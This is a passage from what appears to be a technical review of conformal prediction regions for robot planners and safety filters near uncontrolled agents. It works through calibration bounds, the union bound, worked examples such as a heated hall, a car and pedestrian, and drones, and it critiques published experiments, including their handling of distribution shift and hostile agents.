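The method starts from recorded trajectories of the uncontrolled agents. Some of the recordings are used to train a predictor, a neural network that forecasts an agent's next positions from its past ones. The rest, called the calibration set, are used to measure the forecast errors.

A statistical method called conformal prediction turns these errors into a bound. Given K recorded errors and an accepted failure rate δ, the bound is the p-th smallest error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 199 errors and a failure rate of 5%, p = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error.

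This follows from ranking the error of a new trajectory together with the 199 recorded ones. If the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It stays within the bound if it ranks among the lowest 190, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%. This holds for any shape of error distribution and any quality of predictor, although a poor predictor makes the bound wide.

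The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. Among sets of 199 errors, the true rate varies with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

### One region for the whole path

A 20-step plan needs the bounds to hold at every step. Suppose the designer computes a separate bound for each step, and each may fail with probability up to 5%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 20 × 5% = 100%, so the whole path has no guarantee. This worst case can occur if one trajectory in 20 breaks the bound at step 1, a different one in 20 breaks it at step 2, and so on, until every trajectory has broken a bound at some step.

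The designer could instead allow each step a failure rate of 0.25%, which adds up to 5% over 20 steps. But then p is 200 × 0.9975 rounded up, which is 200, and there are only 199 errors, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound would need at least 399 trajectories. With exactly 399, the bound for each step would be the largest error recorded at that step.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by giving each calibration trajectory a single score, its largest error over all agents i and time steps τ:

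R = max ‖Y_τ,i − Ŷ_τ,i‖ / σ_τ,i.

Y is the true position, Ŷ is the predicted position, and σ_τ,i is the largest error in the training data for agent i at step τ. With 199 scores, the 190th smallest, C, bounds the score of a new trajectory with a probability of at least 95%. When this bound holds, every agent stays within Cσ_τ,i of its predicted position at every step, because the score is the largest ratio of prediction error to σ_τ,i over all agents and steps.

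Dividing by σ keeps the region small where the predictions are good. Suppose the largest training error is 0.1 m at step 1 and 2 m at step 20. If C = 0.9, the radius is 0.09 m at step 1 and 1.8 m at step 20. Without the division, the errors at later steps would determine the score, and the radius would be close to 2 m at every step.

### Planning for the worst case inside the region

The planner looks for actions that satisfy the formula wherever the agents move within their regions. Each predicate μ(x, y) ≥ 0 gets a yes-or-no variable z at each step, with the constraint

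min μ(x, y) ≥ ε − M(1 − z),

where the minimum is over all positions y in the region, ε is a small positive number and M a very large one. If z = 1, the predicate has to hold even in the worst case. If z = 0, the constraint has no effect. Further constraints combine these variables according to the formula. "Always" needs z = 1 at every step in its window, and "eventually" needs it at one step or more.

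If the resulting mixed-integer program has a solution, the robot satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − δ. For a rule such as "stay at least 2 m away", the worst-case distance is the predicted distance minus the radius. For other convex functions μ, Yu and colleagues replace the minimum with the equations that a minimiser must satisfy, which makes the program nonconvex and harder to solve.

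A robot that plans only once has to rely on forecasts for the distant future, so the method can also replan at every step. But the latest region may extend beyond the earlier one, which can make the program infeasible even though no agent did anything unusual. Yu and colleagues let each predicate hold for any one of the regions computed so far, which keeps the old plan permissible. The score must then cover all predictions made at earlier steps. They prove that if the first program has a solution, all later ones do too and the robot completes the task, again with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

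### A heated hall and a robot that follows a leader

In the first simulation, the controller heats a public hall beside two meeting rooms whose occupants set their own temperatures. The hall must come within 5°C of both rooms in at most four minutes, then stay that close for an hour. The accepted failure rate was 15%. Yu and colleagues used 500 trajectories for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With replanning, each score covers 1,056 predictions, and bounding each one separately would have required more than 7,000 calibration trajectories.

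| Controller | Runs with an initial plan | Share of these that satisfied the task | Average robustness | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 1,000 | 95.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 s |
| Replanning | 999 | 98.7% | 0.07 | 5.9 s |
| One plan, maximum robustness | 927 | 100% | 2.92 | 1.8 s |
| Replanning, maximum robustness | 923 | 96.4% | 2.80 | 147 s |

The first two controllers minimise heating, so they keep the hall barely within the permitted range. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in the last row to the solver's difficulties with the nonconvex program.

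In the second simulation, a robot has to stay within 2 m of a leader it does not control, avoid three obstacles, and reach a final area between seconds 16 and 18. It succeeded in all 1,000 runs, both with one plan and with replanning, although the guaranteed probability of success was only 85%. The robot can still meet its requirements when the leader leaves its predicted region, so success rates can exceed the guarantee. The published formula for the 2 m rule has a minimum where it needs a maximum. As written, the rule would always be true, so the simulation presumably used a corrected version.

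Neither the room occupants nor the leader reacted to the controlled system, and the test trajectories came from the same simulation as the calibration data. The experiments therefore confirm the calculation without testing its main assumption.

### Prediction regions inside a filter

A few months earlier, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) had applied conformal prediction to reinforcement learning in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*. They trained a neural network to follow an existing policy's path while avoiding the regions around other agents. In simulation, it reduced one policy's collisions by 80%. They split the failure rate over the time steps, as the union bound requires. The network learns to avoid the regions through a training penalty, and nothing checks its output, so the proof does not cover its actual behavior. They also assume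 that the robot does not affect how the other agents move.

*SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops that last assumption and uses a barrier filter. The example is a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The predictor uses the past states of both to forecast the pedestrian's movement over the next 0.1 seconds. Calibration on the same joint data gives a box around the forecast position. The barrier is the car's distance from the nearest point of the box, minus 1 m. Until the next forecast, the filter treats the box as a fixed obstacle and projects a reference input as usual. A learned policy could supply that input, but the simulation did not use one.

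The simulated car drove straight ahead at up to 15 m/s. The pedestrian slowed down and moved aside as a fast car approached, but the pedestrian's movement also had a large random component.

| Filter | Trials with a collision | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.20% | 100% |
| Barrier around the forecast position only | 10.80% | 96.4% |
| Region with a 50% failure rate | 4.21% | 37.6% |
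| Region with a 25% failure rate | 1.96% | 17.5% |
| Region with a 15% failure rate | 1.62% | 14.5% |

The forecast alone barely helped, and almost all of the improvement came from adding the region. Wang and colleagues point out that each figure in the last column is below the accepted failure rate. However, this does not follow from their proposition, which concerns the probability of being safe at the next step. A trial has 100 steps, and the last column gives only the share of collisions that remain.

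The regions are also smaller than the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues define the score as the largest error in a whole trajectory, so a bound on it would cover all 100 steps together. But at the 15% setting, the published bounds are only about 1.5 and 1.4 standard deviations of the pedestrian's random movement along and across the road, which is roughly the size needed for an 85% bound on one coordinate at one step. Both coordinates would stay within their bounds at the same step only about 73% of the time.

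### When people react to the robot

Joint data lets the predictor learn how a pedestrian responds to a car, but it does not make the calibration data representative. In SPARC's calibration data, every car drives at a constant speed, while the filtered car slows near the pedestrian. Suppose pedestrians break the bound in 2% of encounters with fast cars and 8% with slow ones. Calibration on equal numbers of both gives a failure rate of 5%, but a filter that always slows the car raises it to 8%. This effect does not appear in the simulation because the pedestrian's random component is equally large in every situation.

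In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured how large such shifts can be in simulations of vehicles that avoid each other by model predictive control, without control barrier functions or reinforcement learning. They first calibrated prediction regions using controllers that ignored prediction errors, then switched to controllers that kept clear of those regions. When three vehicles all used the regions, 40.4% of positions fell outside them, against a target of 10%. When only one of two vehicles used them, 0.3% of positions fell outside, against a target of 15%, and the overly large regions sometimes caused deadlock.

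Binny and Dixit's remedy is to recalibrate after each change of controller and repeat until the regions stop changing. When they also retrained the predictor each time, the share outside the regions fell to 7.1% with three vehicles, and successful runs rose from 88.5% to 97%. The guarantee applies only once the regions have stopped changing. Without retraining, the regions in the three-vehicle test began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

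Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want each round to be safe as well. They start with a radius large enough for any reaction, record what the other agents do, and then reduce the radius only as far as a bound on their reactions allows. Let r_old be the current radius and q the radius that the new recordings support. If changing the radius to r shifts the others' paths by at most κ|r − r_old|, the new radius has to satisfy

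r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.

For q below r_old, the smallest solution is r = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ). In the drone simulation, r_old was 8 m, κ was 0.6 and the first recordings gave q = 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. Reducing the radius to 1.31 m at once would have ignored that the others may swerve more when the drone flies closer to them. After five updates the radius was about 1 m.

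In this experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steered one drone towards its goal without any information about five others, and a discrete-time barrier filter similar to those in earlier sections corrected the policy's actions. The other drones stayed within the regions in more than 90% of test flights, as intended, and the policy's total reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.7 as the regions shrank. But no drone collided under any of the rules compared, including those that ignored reactions, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

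The result was clearer in a simulation of a pedestrian who backs away from a car. In the early rounds, almost every path fell outside the region when recalibration omitted the extra margin, while the full method maintained the 90% target.

The proof depends on κ, which the designer has to know or estimate. Convergence is proved only for κ below 1/3, so the theorem does not cover the drone experiment, where κ = 0.6. The experiment also calibrates a 90% bound for each of the five drones and uses the largest. By the union bound, this guarantees only a 50% probability that the bound holds for all five drones together. A joint score avoids this problem.

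### When the policy is still learning

In the drone experiment, the policy stayed fixed and only the filter's radius changed. During training, every update can change the robot's behaviour, and with it the data, so a calibrated margin can become unreliable. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports an example. Its margin covers errors in the model of the robot itself rather than in predictions of other agents' movements, but the statistical problem is the same. The margin was designed to cover 95% of errors, and it did so for the policy that had collected the calibration data. For policies that reinforcement learning then produced, coverage fell as low as 3%. Coverage was generally lower the more a policy's actions differed from those in the calibration data.

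Recalibrating on data from the new policies restored coverage but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large, and the motors were then too weak to meet some constraints. Collecting the original data with larger random variations in the actions worked better, because the model then learned the effects of a wider range of actions.

For a final guarantee, Kushwaha and Biron freeze the policy and count unsafe episodes in fresh runs with the filter on. If 59 independent episodes in a row are safe, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of episodes are unsafe. They test several margins in a fixed order and use an exact version of this calculation. Of 120 policies trained without the filter, 114 passed the test when the filter was added, compared with 78 without it.

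This test needs no assumption about the model, so it could also account for people's reactions if the test episodes included people who behave like those the robot will meet. But it covers only the frozen policy, so it does not measure safety during training, and any further update requires new episodes.

### Changed surroundings and hostile agents

Other agents may also move differently for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) assume that the robot can measure a quantity that reflects such changes. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of this quantity. The robot then calibrates on synthetic errors that match current conditions and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

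Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, in ten environments increasingly different from the original. The method's regions kept their 90% coverage in all ten, while regions calibrated once on the original data led to frequent collisions when the robot planned only at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even where the regions were wrong. The method took up to half a second per step, but the simulated vehicle's time step was an eighth of a second, so a real vehicle might need faster computation. They leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

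Hostile agents are harder to handle. Suppose 2% of pedestrians behave in ways that never occur in the calibration data. A region with 95% coverage still contains the paths of at least 0.98 × 95% ≈ 93% of all pedestrians, so average coverage barely changes. But coverage may be zero for someone who wants to cause a collision, because that person can always choose a path outside the region. Adding a margin for distribution shift helps only if the attack stays within the assumed limit on the shift.

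None of these experiments included an agent that tried to collide with the robot. Against such an agent, the filter needs a bound on what the agent can physically do, like the speed limits in the vessels' filters. This bound is much wider than one calibrated from data. Calibration data may place a pedestrian within 40 cm of the position forecast for one second ahead, but in that second a person who can run at 5 m/s could reach any point within 5 m.
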